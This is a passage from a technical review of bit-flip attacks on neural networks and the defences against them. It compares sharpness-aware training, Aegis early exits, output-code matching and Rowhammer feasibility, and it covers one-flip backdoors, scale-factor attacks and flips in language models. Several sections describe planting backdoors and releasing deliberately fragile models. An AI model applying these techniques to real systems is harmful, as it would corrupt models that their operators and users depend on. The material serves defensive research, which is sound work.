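Hessian-aware training is a late entry among methods for finding flat regions. The best known is sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM, which researchers introduced to make networks more accurate on new data. It never calculates curvature. Instead, each step looks for a nearby point where the loss is high and trains the network to do better there. The objective is

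min over w of max over ε of L(w + ε), with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

where ε is a change to all the weights together, ‖ε‖ is its Euclidean length and ρ is the radius of the search. Finding the true maximum would take too long, so SAM takes one step of length ρ in the direction of the gradient, calculates a new gradient there and applies it to the original weights. If the gradient for two weights is (3, 4) and ρ is 0.05, it tests the network with the weights shifted by (0.03, 0.04). Each update therefore needs two gradient calculations.

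SAM commonly uses a radius of 0.05 on CIFAR-10, which limits the combined change to millions of weights. Flipping the top bit of a weight in an 8-bit layer changes that weight by slightly more than the layer's largest weight. The change therefore exceeds the radius in any layer with a weight above 0.05, and the change of 1.28 in the earlier example is about 26 times the radius. SAM trains the network to tolerate small changes spread across many weights, which is presumably why *FAT-RABBIT* introduced M-SAM for large changes.

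Pranto and colleagues found that SAM didn't help. In BaseNet, their small MNIST network, 10,621 of the 21,840 weights were erratic after SAM, compared with 10,544 after ordinary training. HERO, a method designed to withstand small, bounded changes to the weights, reduced the number only to 10,274, while Hessian-aware training reduced it to 8,482.

In *SAMSON*, Mordido, Henwood and colleagues (2022) judged SAM and their own variant of it much more favourably. Their variant, also called SAMSON, adjusts the size of the test step for each weight. In one version, the step is proportional to the gradient times (|w| / m)², where m is the largest weight magnitude in the layer. For a weight of 0.1, the factor (|w| / m)² is 0.25 in a layer whose largest weight is 0.2, but 0.01 in a layer whose largest weight is 1. The adjustment keeps the disturbance comparable between layers with very different weight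 ranges.

They studied imprecise weights in analog chips, not bit flips. An analog chip stores each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory device. Conductance is never exact, so they multiplied every weight by a random factor with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of up to 0.4. At a standard deviation of 0.4, a weight of 0.05 typically moves by 0.02, while a top-bit flip in the example layer moves it by 1.28. Proportional noise also barely changes weights near zero, which are the weights that progressive bit search most often turned into large ones.

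Under this noise, networks trained with SAM and its variants kept more accuracy than ordinary ones on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and SAMSON usually did best. The differences were smaller on ImageNet, where the researchers only fine-tuned a trained ResNet-18 for ten epochs. Combining the methods with weight clipping gave the largest gains under strong noise but somewhat reduced accuracy without noise. Within each type of training, networks with sharper loss surfaces lost more accuracy when the noise was added. The ranking was the same in simulations that used measurements from a million real memory devices, where networks trained with SAMSON kept the most accuracy a year after the weights were written to the chip.

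SAM's advantage depends on the size of the disturbance. In *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026) compared SAM with random weight perturbation, which adds random noise to the weights at each training step. They tested ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with noise proportional to the largest weight in each filter, the group of weights that produces one output channel. The table gives the accuracy at the best training setting for each noise level.

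| Noise relative to largest weight | Ordinary training | SAM | Random perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.31% | 81.15% | 78.96% |
| 2% | 77.24% | 79.12% | 77.65% |
| 3% | 71.95% | 76.82% | 76.26% |
| 5% | 56.21% | 66.51% | 71.04% |
| 7% | 47.09% | 53.61% | 61.36% |

SAM was best at noise levels up to 3 percent, and random perturbation was best above that. Increasing SAM's radius to 0.8 reduced accuracy under the strongest noise to 19.02 percent, far below that of ordinary training. Jacobson and colleagues found that large SAM steps drive a network into flat regions before it has learned much. Gradients there are tiny, so learning stalls. Starting with a radius of zero and gradually increasing it raised SAM's accuracy at 7 percent noise from 53.61 to 60.24 percent, but the same schedule raised random perturbation's accuracy to 65.27 percent.

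They also found that the best training noise was always stronger than the test noise. At 5 percent test noise, for example, training at 6 percent gave the best result.

Even 7 percent noise is small compared with a top-bit flip, which changes a weight by about 100 percent of the layer's largest weight. The comparison is imperfect because the noise affects every weight and a flip affects only one. Still, given the trend, it is unsurprising that SAM did not help BaseNet, where a flip can multiply a weight by 2^128. The favourable results mostly involve small errors in every weight, while the unfavourable ones mostly involve a single very large error.

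The two groups' results do partly conflict, though. In the experiments of Pranto and colleagues, SAM hardly flattened the loss surface. It lowered the average trace on CIFAR-10 from 3,809 to 3,677, a small change next to standard deviations of 800 to 900, and raised the trace on MNIST. It also reduced MNIST accuracy from 98.90 to 97.15 percent, whereas Mordido and colleagues found that SAM usually improved accuracy. Pranto and colleagues don't list SAM's radius among the settings they tuned, so a poorly chosen radius may have contributed to SAM's poor results.

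Quantized networks lie between these extremes because a flip in them causes a large but bounded change. *FlatENN* (2023) studied bit flips and permanently stuck bits in such networks. Under these faults, networks trained to have many zero activations were up to 11.13 percent less accurate than standard quantized ones. *FlatENN* attributed much of this weakness to sharper loss surfaces and proposed a version of SAM for quantized training as a remedy. These faults resemble an attacker's flips more closely than analog noise does, but they were not selected by a search for maximum damage.

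Pranto and colleagues compared SAM with their own method only on single flips in a floating-point MNIST network, but reported their largest gains on 8-bit ImageNet networks under progressive bit search. Running that attack on an 8-bit ResNet-18 trained with a well-tuned SAM would be a modest experiment, and it would settle whether the extra computation needed to estimate the Hessian trace adds any robustness that SAM does not provide.

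## Retraining around the most vulnerable bits

A defender can look in advance for the few weights that an attacker would choose, instead of flattening the whole loss surface. Galil and colleagues measured how well this works when the defender can protect those weights directly, for example by storing several copies of their bits. Up to ten flips from progressive bit search reduced the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-18 by 88.87 percent on average. Protecting 100 weights limited the drop to 58.83 percent, and protecting about 1 percent of the weights prevented any drop.

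Robust training has to prepare the network to work with damaged values. *Aegis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) does this without changing the original weights, by training small classifiers attached to the network's inner layers.

### How Aegis works

Each added classifier has two layers and predicts an image's class from the output of one of the network's inner layers. The network can therefore produce a prediction before the computation reaches layers that an attacker has damaged. For every image, the computer draws three to five classifiers at random, counting the network's own final layer as one of them. It uses the prediction of the first one whose confidence exceeds a threshold of 80 to 95 percent, or of the last one drawn if none does. Because the draw is random, an attacker can't know in advance which classifier's prediction the computer will use.

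Robust training is a separate step that prepares the classifiers for damage in the layers below them:

1. The computer copies the trained network and calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to every stored bit.
2. It flips the bits with the largest gradients, ignoring their sign.
3. It recalculates the gradients in the damaged copy and flips more bits, for a fixed number of rounds.
4. It runs each training image through the original network and the damaged copy.
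5. It trains each classifier to predict the correct class from both versions of its layer's output.

For the classifier on layer i, training minimizes

L(C_i(F_i(x)), y) + L(C_i(F̂_i(x)), y)

where x is an image, y its class and C_i the classifier. F_i(x) is the layer's output in the original network and F̂_i(x) its output in the damaged copy. The formula resembles that of adversarial bit error training, but here the gradient updates only C_i. The original weights stay as easy to damage as before, and the classifiers learn to recognize images from distorted layer outputs.

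The method simulates only some of the damage an attacker could do. It flips bits only in the original network, although an attacker could also flip bits in the added classifiers' weights. It also uses a single damaged copy, whereas adversarial bit error training searches for new flips for every batch. Because the ranking ignores the gradient's sign, some of the simulated flips may lower the loss instead of raising it.

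### How much the training step adds

Wang and colleagues tested quantized ResNet-32 and VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and STL-10 (a set of larger images in ten classes). To isolate the effect of robust training, they used one attack, ProFlip, which can flip bits in any layer. ProFlip plants a backdoor that makes the network assign images carrying a small trigger pattern to a class the attacker chose. The attack success rate is the share of images with the trigger that the network assigns to that class.

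The table gives the average success rate with 50 flips over the eight combinations of network and dataset. The adapted attack takes all the added classifiers into account when it chooses bits. With fixed early exits, every image leaves at the first classifier that is confident enough.

| Defence | Standard ProFlip | Adapted ProFlip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 88% |
| Fixed early exits | 53% | 75% |
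| Random early exits | 29% | 46% |
| Random early exits and robust training | 22% | 37% |

Random exits account for about 90 percent of the total reduction in attack success rate under the standard attack and just over 80 percent under the adapted one. Robust training contributes the rest. Its effect is modest, but it lowered the success rate in all 16 comparisons, by 2.3 to 17.7 percentage points. The largest drop, from 51.4 to 33.7 percent, was for VGG-16 on CIFAR-100 under the adapted attack.

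Damage near the input is the hardest for early exits to handle, because it reaches almost every classifier. Wang and colleagues therefore restricted ProFlip to the first three inner layers. They conclude that this attack is ineffective, but it succeeded more often than the adapted attack in six of the eight cases, with success rates of up to 51.7 percent. Its main drawback for the attacker is a drop of 6.2 to 27.8 points in accuracy on ordinary images, which an operator could notice.

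Wang and colleagues tested Aegis against two other targeted attacks, but did not isolate the effect of robust training on either. TBT plants a backdoor by flipping bits only in the final layer. TA-LBF, from *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits*, also changes only the final layer, but it alters the classification of a single chosen image. Early exits bypass that layer for most images, and with Aegis the success rates were 10.1 to 36 percent for TBT and 0.3 to 20.1 percent for TA-LBF. When the attacks also flipped bits in the last layer of every added classifier, their success rates rose to as much as 58.1 percent for TBT and 60.8 percent for TA-LBF. Robust training probably helps little here, because it never simulates flips in the classifiers.

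In the same experiments, TBT with 50 flips succeeded more often on binarized networks than on undefended ones in five of the eight cases. On VGG-16 with CIFAR-10, for example, its success rate was 90.4 percent on the binarized network and 71.1 percent on the undefended one. One likely reason is that TBT gives new values to a limited set of weights, which can take several flips per weight in an 8-bit network but at most one in a binary network.

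With Aegis, progressive bit search also needed more flips to reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. In six of the eight cases the count rose by a factor of 2 to 4.8, for example from 20 to 96 for ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10. In the other two it rose from 7 to 269 and from 117 to 3,068. Wang and colleagues give one count per network and don't separate the effect of robust training from that of random exits, so these figures are weak evidence for the training step.

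The complete defence lowered accuracy by 0.28 to 1.96 percentage points, with an average of 1.2, while binarization lowered it by an average of 4.1. Training the extra classifiers took between an eighth and a third of the time needed to train the original network. They more than tripled the size of ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, from 1.9 to 6.1 megabytes, but enlarged VGG-16 only from 58.3 to 65.6 megabytes. Because many images exit the network early, predictions on two small devices took about half as long as before.

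Wang and colleagues call Aegis non-intrusive because it doesn't change the original weights. Yan, Qiu and Zhang (2025) disagree in *ObfusBFA*. They list Aegis among the defences that need substantial changes to a network's weights or design, which are often difficult to make once the network is in use. Their alternative hides the memory positions of vulnerable bits and needs neither retraining nor training data.

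### An independent test

Saragih, Goel and colleagues (2024) tested the defence in *An Empirical Study of Aegis*, a course project at the University of Toronto. They trained ResNet-32 and VGG-16 on either MNIST or CIFAR-10, froze the weights and trained the added classifiers on MNIST. They gave one set of classifiers Aegis's robust training and another ordinary training. They trained a third set with data augmentation, which used rotated, shifted, scaled, blurred or partly erased copies of the digits and no simulated bit flips.

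The table gives the success rates of standard ProFlip with 50 flips. All the networks used random exits.

| Network and original training data | Ordinary training | Robust training | Data augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, MNIST | 34.9% | 22.4% | 11.5% |
| VGG-16, MNIST | 11.6% | 14.5% | 12.0% |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 14.9% | 13.4% | 12.7% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 15.2% | 14.4% | 10.6% |

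Robust training clearly helped in one network, made little difference in two and slightly increased the success rate in the fourth. Data augmentation did better than robust training in all four. Some of the gain that Wang and colleagues measured may therefore come from showing the classifiers more varied inputs rather than from simulating an attacker's flips. An experiment with data augmentation on their harder datasets would test this.

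The differences of one or two points are too small to mean much, and Saragih and colleagues did not test the adapted attack, under which robust training had its largest effect. Their results don't overturn the original ones, but they make the benefit of choosing vulnerable bits by gradient uncertain, because a much simpler method did at least as well.

As a side effect, robust training made three of the four networks less accurate than ordinary training did on digits altered by noise, blurring or small rotations. In the ResNet-32 first trained on CIFAR-10, for example, accuracy was 60.6 percent instead of 70.3. Saragih and colleagues report that robust training also made networks less accurate on images manipulated by an attacker, but the evidence for this is mixed. Under mild manipulation, it lowered accuracy in the two networks first trained on CIFAR-10, in one case from 89.7 to 61.5 percent,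 though it usually raised accuracy in the two first trained on MNIST.

They also criticize the random exits. On MNIST, most predictions came from the earlier classifiers, because even an early layer can recognize a simple digit with high confidence. An attacker who expects easy images could concentrate on those classifiers. Wang and colleagues had chosen the confidence threshold and the number of candidate classifiers for each dataset to spread the exits evenly, and they warn that poor choices weaken the defence. Saragih and colleagues don't report adjusting either setting for MNIST, so better settings might spread the exits more evenly.

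### Recoding the output layer

Targeted attacks often focus on the final layer because an ordinary classifier has a separate row of weights there for each class. Changing the row for "cat" can raise the cat score without affecting the scores for other animals, so the attack stays hidden. Özdenizci and Legenstein (2022), in *Improving Robustness Against Stealthy Weight Bit-Flip Attacks by Output Code Matching*, replace this layer and retrain the network so that no output belongs to a single class.

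In their method, each class has a code of +1s and −1s, and the network learns to output the code of the correct class. The score for a class is the sum of the outputs, each multiplied by the corresponding value in that class's code. The codes of any two classes differ in half of their positions.

With codes of length 16, a network that outputs the dog code perfectly gives "dog" a score of 16 and "cat" a score of 0, because the two codes agree in 8 positions and differ in 8. Reversing one output where the codes differ lowers the dog score by 2 and raises the cat score by 2. After four reversals the scores are tied at 8, so the attacker has to reverse at least five outputs to make "cat" score higher. Each output also contributes to the score of every other class, so these changes disturb predictions for other images and make the attack easier to notice.

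On ImageNet, Özdenizci and Legenstein started from a trained ResNet-50, gave it a new final layer and fine-tuned it for 60 epochs. They then attacked the network with the stealthy single-class attack from *T-BFA*. The attacker knew the codes and could flip bits in any layer. The table gives averages over 500 attacks on 8-bit networks.

| Training | Accuracy before attack | Flip count | Accuracy on other classes after attack |
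|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.92% | 7.69 | 68.64% |
| Piecewise clustering, λ = 0.0001 | 74.64% | 26.24 | 57.64% |
| Piecewise clustering, λ = 0.0005 | 68.73% | 48.65 | 54.81% |
| Codes of length 1,024 | 72.71% | 121.26 | 50.93% |
| Codes of length 2,048 | 73.25% | 145.05 | 50.63% |

The longer codes raised the average number of flips an attack needed 19-fold, to 145, and lowered accuracy by 2.7 points. But the standard deviation was 366 flips. Flip counts can't be negative, so a few very difficult attacks must have pulled the average up, and a typical attack probably needed far fewer flips than the average. An attacker who can choose which class to redirect could look for one that takes few flips.

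Part of the gain may also come from misleading gradients, as with the binary activations in *RA-BNN*. The new output layer uses the tanh function, which is almost flat near +1 and −1. At an output of 0.99, its slope is only 0.02, so the gradient can be very small even for weights that could reverse that output.

Özdenizci and Legenstein trained an 8-bit ResNet-20 from scratch on CIFAR-10. Codes of length 64 raised the flip count from 27.91 to 281.75 and lowered accuracy from 92.25 to 90.26 percent. Against TA-LBF, the count rose from 5.42 to 73.65, and the attack's success rate on the chosen images fell from 100 to 72.4 percent. They had to rewrite this attack's objective because the original relies on a separate output for each class, so their version may not be the strongest possible.

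Adding piecewise clustering to codes of length 16 raised the *T-BFA* count from 95.65 to 113.24 flips but reduced accuracy by 3.1 points. Doubling the code length instead raised the count to 127.88 with no loss of accuracy. The codes also protect the final layer against random errors. With codes of length 1,024, the ImageNet network kept its accuracy when 30 percent of the bits in that layer were faulty. Özdenizci and Legenstein designed the method for stealthy attacks, and these results don't show how well it resists untargeted ones.

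### Training that lowers the flip count

Someone who influences training can also make a network easier to attack. Dong, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *One-bit Flip is All You Need*, consider an attacker who is a company insider or who publishes trained networks for download. The attacker releases a network that behaves normally, then later flips bits in the victim's copy so that it misclassifies one chosen image.

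The released networks needed an average of 1.02 to 1.18 flips, depending on the architecture, dataset and number of bits per weight. An ordinary 8-bit VGG-19 on ImageNet took between 68 and 206 flips with the attacks that Dong and colleagues tried, while the released version took 1.15. Even after the flip, its overall accuracy was 74.09 percent, compared with 74.16 percent for the original network. A detector designed to find backdoors flagged none of the released networks (100 in each of eight settings), which contain no malicious behaviour before the flip.

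Older attacks also needed far fewer flips against these networks, so the weakness does not depend on the attack that Dong and colleagues designed for them. The table shows the counts for 8-bit networks on CIFAR-10. Its last column gives the counts after the victim fine-tuned the released network on 128 clean images.

| Network and attack | Original network | Released network | Released network after fine-tuning |
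|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, T-BFA | 38.32 | 1.01 | 5.11 |
| ResNet-18, TA-LBF | 73.16 | 6.55 | 3.49 |
| VGG-16, T-BFA | 8.75 | 1.01 | 1.32 |
| VGG-16, TA-LBF | 32.89 | 6.11 | 3.15 |

After fine-tuning, the planned flip worked in only 31.8 percent of cases for ResNet-18 and 51.3 percent for VGG-16, but an attacker who searched again still needed very few flips. Changing which bit is critical is therefore much easier than making the network robust. *BitHydra* (2025) reports a similar result for its attack, which forces language models to produce extremely long answers. Fine-tuning meant to displace the critical bits shortened the answers somewhat, but they still averaged at least 1,775 tokens (words or pieces of words) in all three models tested.

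*Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) cites the one-flip result as a reason to assume, by default, an attacker who can change a single weight. This assumption is a sensible worst case for a network from an untrusted source. It is too pessimistic as an estimate for targeted attacks on ordinarily trained networks, because the average of about one flip holds only when the attacker has influenced training.

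Dong and colleagues' results show that architecture, storage format and accuracy don't determine how many bit flips an attack needs. Training reduced the number from dozens to about one with all three unchanged or nearly so, and output codes raised it from about 8 to 145 in a network of the same size class. Lowering the number is easier than raising it, because an attacker has to create only one weak point for one image, while a defender has to remove them for every image and every kind of attack. A buyer who tests a downloaded network with untargeted progressive bit search could easily miss such a weak point, because the flip that exploits it barely changes overall accuracy.

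## What a higher flip count is worth on real memory

Flip counts such as 13 or 145 come from simulations in which every bit the attacker chooses flips. On a real chip, Rowhammer flips only certain weak cells, and the attacker can't choose where they are. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes single flips as remarkably precise but several chosen flips at once as a significant challenge. Weak cells are sparse, and a technique that flips one often fails on another. A defence that raises the flip count could therefore make an attack infeasible, depending on how many weak cells the memory has and how many different bits would serve the attacker equally well.

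### How many cells can flip

The table compares measurements from 2025 and 2026, all without error correction. A bank is a section of a memory chip.

| Memory | Study | Flips counted | Flips per gigabyte | Weak cells per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 graphics card | *GPUHammer* | 8 in four banks | 16 | 0.002 |
| RTX A4000 graphics card | Lin and colleagues | 18,192 in four banks | 73,000 | 8.5 |
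| RTX A6000 graphics card | Lin and colleagues | 57,247 in four banks | 114,000 | 13 |
| RTX A5000 graphics card | Lin and colleagues | 94,389 in four banks | 378,000 | 44 |
| DDR4 server memory | Abumandour and colleagues | 20,088 in 64 megabytes | 321,000 | 37 |

The two A6000 results differ mainly because the attack improved. On their own A6000, Lin and colleagues got 22 flips with the *GPUHammer* method and 57,247 with their new one. A low count may therefore reflect a weak attack rather than sound memory, and a flip count that attackers could not reach in 2025 may have been reachable a year later. *GPUHammer* found no flips on an A100 or a laptop RTX 3080, but nobody has shown that stronger methods would also fail there.

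Some studies report total flips without the amount of memory tested, which makes their results hard to compare. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that an attack called GeForge caused 1,171 flips on an RTX 3060 and 202 on an A6000. Lin and colleagues convert the A6000 result to 18 flips per gigabyte, barely more than *GPUHammer* achieved.

Not every counted flip is useful to an attacker. Lin and colleagues counted every cell that flipped under any of four test patterns, but whether a cell flips depends partly on the data stored around it. A flip's position within the byte also matters. Only one of the eight *GPUHammer* flips was in the top position, where it could hit the most significant bit of an 8-bit weight. That flip went from 1 to 0, so it could affect only negative weights.

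Error-correcting codes make a much bigger difference. On these graphics cards, they repair one flipped bit in every 16 bytes and detect two. *GPUHammer* reports that they take up 6.5 percent of the memory and slow machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 percent. Several cloud providers leave them off by default. With error correction switched on, Lin and colleagues caused 94 errors in four banks of the A6000 that the code detected but could not repair, and one triple flip that changed data silently. Each detected error made the card unusable until a reset, so an attacker trying to alter weights would crash the card many times for each silent change. With error correction on, needing even a few flips is therefore a serious obstacle, although the attacker can still interrupt the service.

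An attacker can also flip bits in the page tables, which record where each program's data lies in memory, instead of in the weights. These flips can give a program access to memory that belongs to others. Lin and colleagues took control of a machine this way even with error correction on. Someone with that access can overwrite any weight directly, so the flip count no longer matters.

### Fixed lists and substitute bits

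Suppose, for illustration, that 1 percent of cells can flip in the needed direction, that each cell is weak independently of the others, and that the network stays in one place in memory. An attacker with a fixed list of k bits can then flip all of them with probability 0.01^k. This is 10^−26 for the 13 flips needed against an ordinary ResNet-18 and 10^−62 for the 31 needed against a Hessian-aware one. Under these assumptions, even the 13-flip attack is practically impossible, so the higher count adds little practical protection.

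Now suppose that at each step, 300 different bits would do nearly the same damage. The chance that none of them is in a weak cell is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent, so the attacker has about a 95 percent chance of being able to take the step. The table shows the chance of completing every step for different numbers of substitute bits.

| Suitable bits at each step | Chance per step | Chance of 13 steps | Chance of 31 steps |
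|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10^−26 | 10^−62 |
| 30 | 26% | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 10^18 |
| 300 | 95% | 52% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The number of suitable bits matters as well as the flip count. With 300 suitable bits, raising the flip count from 13 to 31 cuts the attacker's chance by a little more than half, but with 1,000 it hardly changes that chance. Reducing the suitable bits from 300 to 30 would protect a 13-flip network far better than raising its flip count to 31.

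The calculation assumes that every step has its own separate set of substitutes, that all the substitutes do equal damage, and that one missed step ends the attack. A real attacker who missed a step could flip a less damaging bit or take more steps, so the last assumption favours the defender. Overlap between the sets would make the steps succeed or fail together.

Treating nearby cells as independent seems reasonable. Lin and colleagues found 387 pairs of weak cells within the same 16 bytes in the banks they tested, compared with about 335 expected if the cells were scattered independently.

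### What the measured rates imply

One percent is 10,000 cells per million, far above any rate in the first table. On the DDR4 server, about half the flips went in each direction, so around 19 cells per million were usable for a particular flip. If the network stayed in one place, even 300 substitutes would give the attacker only about a 0.6 percent chance per step.

But computers usually place data in pages of 4 kilobytes, and an attacker can sometimes influence which physical page holds which part of the network. A given bit is then reachable if any of the available pages has a weak cell at the right position. At the server's rate, a choice of about 540 pages, or 2 megabytes, makes 1 percent of the network's bits reachable, the same share as in the illustration. With 262,144 pages, or one gigabyte, 99.3 percent are reachable.

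An attacker with a gigabyte of memory to choose from has a 0.993^k chance of reaching every bit on a fixed list of k bits, if no two are on the same page. That is about 91 percent for 13 bits and 79 percent for 31. With half as many weak cells, the chances fall to about 31 and 6 percent. With 0.01 weak cells per million, the chance of reaching even one chosen bit is below 0.3 percent. The longer list therefore helps most at intermediate densities, because even the shorter list is out of reach in very sparse memory and both are within reach in very dense memory.

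These figures assume that an attacker can match pages freely, which may not be true of a real attacker. Abumandour and colleagues use a more cautious formula that reserves a separate share of the memory for each listed bit. For 13 bits at the server's rate, it gives a chance of about 3 in 10 million.

Two listed bits that share a page are much harder to reach, because one physical page must have weak cells at both positions. At the server's rate, only about one gigabyte in 11,000 would contain such a page. A defence that forces the attacker to use several bits close together could therefore be worth more than its flip count suggests. Small networks may also benefit, since they occupy few pages.

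An attacker does not have to fix the list of bits in advance. *DeepHammer* (2020) searches only among bits that the memory can actually flip, with at most one per page, so if the best bit is unreachable, it picks the next best one. Abumandour and colleagues compared the two approaches on simulated memory with very few weak cells. Progressive bit search, with its list fixed in advance, never reduced any of six image classifiers to guessing, although 6 to 19 flips were enough for four of them when every flip worked. *DeepHammer*'s flips succeeded, but at 0.01 weak cells per million, they did too little damage to reduce any classifier to guessing.

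Where the attacker can reach enough good substitutes, a higher flip count mainly makes the attack take longer, and often not much longer. Abumandour and colleagues report that a complete attack in earlier work took 66 to 96 seconds, not counting the search for weak cells. Lin and colleagues found about one new flip per second on the A5000.

### Counting the substitutes

Several experiments suggest that substitutes are common. *GPUHammer* used a single weak cell that always flipped the top exponent bit of a 16-bit floating-point weight, and moved the network in memory so that the cell fell on a different, randomly chosen weight each time. Across five ImageNet classifiers, the largest relative drop in accuracy averaged 20 percent after two attempts and more than 99 percent after eight. Quantized networks have substitutes too, since attacks still did severe damage after Rakin and colleagues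 protected the final layer and after Galil and colleagues protected 100 chosen weights.

*SBFA* (2025) counts substitutes directly for attacks that need only one flip. In Qwen3-4B, a language model with about 4 billion weights, it identified 15 bits that could each ruin performance on a multiple-choice test when the weights were 16-bit floating-point numbers, and 3 when they were 8-bit integers. If an attacker could reach 1 percent of bits, the chance of reaching at least one of these bits would be 14 percent in the first case and 3 percent in the second. The flip count does not show this difference because it is one in both cases.

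Among studies of robust training, Pranto and colleagues come closest to such a count. An attacker who wants only a serious loss of accuracy needs just one erratic parameter, and any of them will do. Hessian-aware training reduced their number in ResNet-50 from 5.28 to 4.46 million. At the DDR4 server's rate of about 19 flips from 0 to 1 per million cells, around 99 of the dangerous bits would lie on weak cells before this training and 84 afterwards, even if the attacker didn't try to move the network in memory. In memory with as few weak cells as *GPUHammer* found, the chance that any dangerous bit lies on one would be about 1 percent or less in both cases. The training therefore makes little practical difference at either extreme.

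Rahaman and Bhunia also looked beyond the single worst bit, averaging the damage of the 100 worst flips in a network with a limited weight range. Both measurements cover only the first flip, but an attack on a quantized network usually needs several, and each flip can change which bits are dangerous next. None of these robust-training experiments includes a count of the substitutes at every step. One way to measure their effect would be to attack an ordinary and a hardened network with the *DeepHammer* search on the same simulated maps of weak cells, and compare how often each attack succeeds.

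### One-flip backdoors

A higher flip count also doesn't help if it was measured against a different attack from the one the network faces. Li and colleagues showed that one flip can plant a backdoor in a full-precision (32-bit floating-point) network. On average across four image datasets and several architectures, including a vision transformer, the attack succeeded on 99.6 percent of images carrying the trigger pattern and reduced accuracy on images without it by only 0.06 percent.

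The flip has to be mild to stay hidden. In the paper's example, a flip changes a weight from 0.75 to 1.5, whereas flipping its top exponent bit would change it to about 2.5 × 10^38. The milder flip barely affects overall accuracy, so the weight need not be erratic. A network could therefore have no erratic parameters and still be vulnerable to such a flip.

The attacker needs to know the weights but, unlike in the one-flip attack of Dong and colleagues, does not need to influence training. One flip is therefore a realistic assumption even for an ordinarily trained network. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* introduces a similar attack that also works on quantized networks, with an average success rate of 98.9 percent.

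Li and colleagues describe their attack as resilient to backdoor defences, but their summary of the results mentions neither robust training nor fine-tuning. They note that inspection and fine-tuning before release can remove backdoors planted during training. Their attack flips a bit after release, when both steps are over.

### Scale factors

Most robust training limits the damage from flips in individual weights. But in a quantized network, one scale factor multiplies a whole group of weights. If a flip changes a layer's scale from 0.01 to 0.02, every weight in that layer doubles, no matter how evenly training has distributed them. The same is true of binarized networks.

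In *Your Scale Factors are My Weapon*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in quantized vision transformers by flipping bits in their scale factors. With 50 flips, the attack succeeded on more than 90 percent of triggered images in all five architectures, while earlier attacks typically stayed below 80 percent. It needed 8 to 20 times fewer flips than the best previous attack for an equal or higher success rate. It also kept the flips at least 4 kilobytes apart, so an attacker doesn't need to find several weak cells in one page.

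A reduction of this size could cancel most or all of the gain from a defence that had raised the flip count tenfold against attacks on weights. The comparison is rough because the attack works on different networks from those in most robust-training experiments. The summary of the results reports no test against robust training or fine-tuning. Liu and Chen left scale factors out of their own tests, but they cite evidence that existing protection for critical bits is insufficient against such attacks.

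Flips outside the weights can also make a network fail. Gongye and Fei studied single flips of this kind in quantized networks. According to Abumandour and colleagues, their paper, *One Flip Away from Chaos*, found that one flip in a scale factor could be enough.

Group normalization might offer some protection against flips in scale factors, since it cancels any constant factor applied to a whole layer. It would not protect scales that cover only part of a normalized group. Stutz and colleagues used group normalization for other reasons and did not test such flips.

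### Attackers who don't know the weights

Keeping a network's weights secret is not a complete defence against bit-flip attacks, even though progressive bit search needs the exact weights. Abumandour and colleagues showed that an attacker who knows a quantized network's architecture, but not its weights, gradients or data, can attack it by flipping any bits in its small higher-precision arrays, such as its biases.

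When every flip worked, the attack reduced six image classifiers and four language models to guessing in 81.5 to 100 percent of runs. The median successful run took at most 24 flips. In simulated memory with only 0.01 weak cells per million, the attack still succeeded in up to 84 percent of runs, because a very large number of bits can substitute for one another. Under the researchers' placement model, the chance of landing at least one useful flip was 95 percent or more, compared with 0.26 percent for flipping one exact bit. On the real DDR4 server, the median accuracy of all ten models fell to within 2.2 percentage points of guessing.

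Unlike the studies of scale factors and one-flip backdoors, this study reports tests against both robust training and fine-tuning. Aegis raised the median number of flips needed to reduce ResNet-18 to guessing from 4 to 6. In its original tests, Aegis had raised the number of flips that progressive bit search needed by a factor of up to 38. Most of the vulnerable arrays feed nearly all of the classifiers that Aegis adds, so the classifiers fail together. Training those classifiers on this attack's flips raised the median to 10, but the attack still succeeded in 99 percent of runs.

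The researchers also fine-tuned the six image classifiers for 50 epochs while the attack flipped up to four bits per epoch. Fine-tuning changed as many as 40 percent of the 8-bit weights, which would make a fixed list of bits out of date. The attack still reduced four of the classifiers to guessing in every run. In the other two, the weight updates repaired some of the damage, and the attack reduced ResNet-18 to guessing in 92 percent of runs and ResNet-50 in 44 percent. ResNet-50's average accuracy still fell from 96.1 to 24.6 percent. The researchers used ordinary fine-tuning, with no step designed to resist the flips.

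They did not test binarization, weight clipping, random bit error training or Hessian-aware training. They argue that binarization would not help, because binarized networks usually keep these arrays at higher precision to preserve accuracy. The vulnerable arrays are a small part of the stored bits in five of the six image classifiers, and less than 0.04 percent in the language models. Protecting them with stronger error correction would therefore add little memory, and robust training could then concentrate on the weights.

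## How large language models fail under bit flips

Even if stronger error correction protects a language model's small higher-precision arrays, billions of 8-bit weights remain exposed. Many of the training methods tested on image classifiers reduce how much a flip changes such a weight. But the damage also depends on the activation that the weight multiplies, and a few activations in language models are extremely large.

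A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, and perplexity measures how unsure it is of those predictions. A perplexity of 100 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing evenly among 100 tokens. Without bit flips, the 7-billion-weight model Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.18 on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

### Chosen and random flips in eight models

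Liu and Chen attacked eight language models with 8-bit weights, from OPT-125M (125 million weights) to Qwen2.5-14B (14 billion). Progressive bit search pushed every undefended model past a perplexity of 100 in 2 to 18 flips. A 2019 attack broke ResNet-50 with 11 flips, a similar number, although the largest language model has more than 500 times as many weights.

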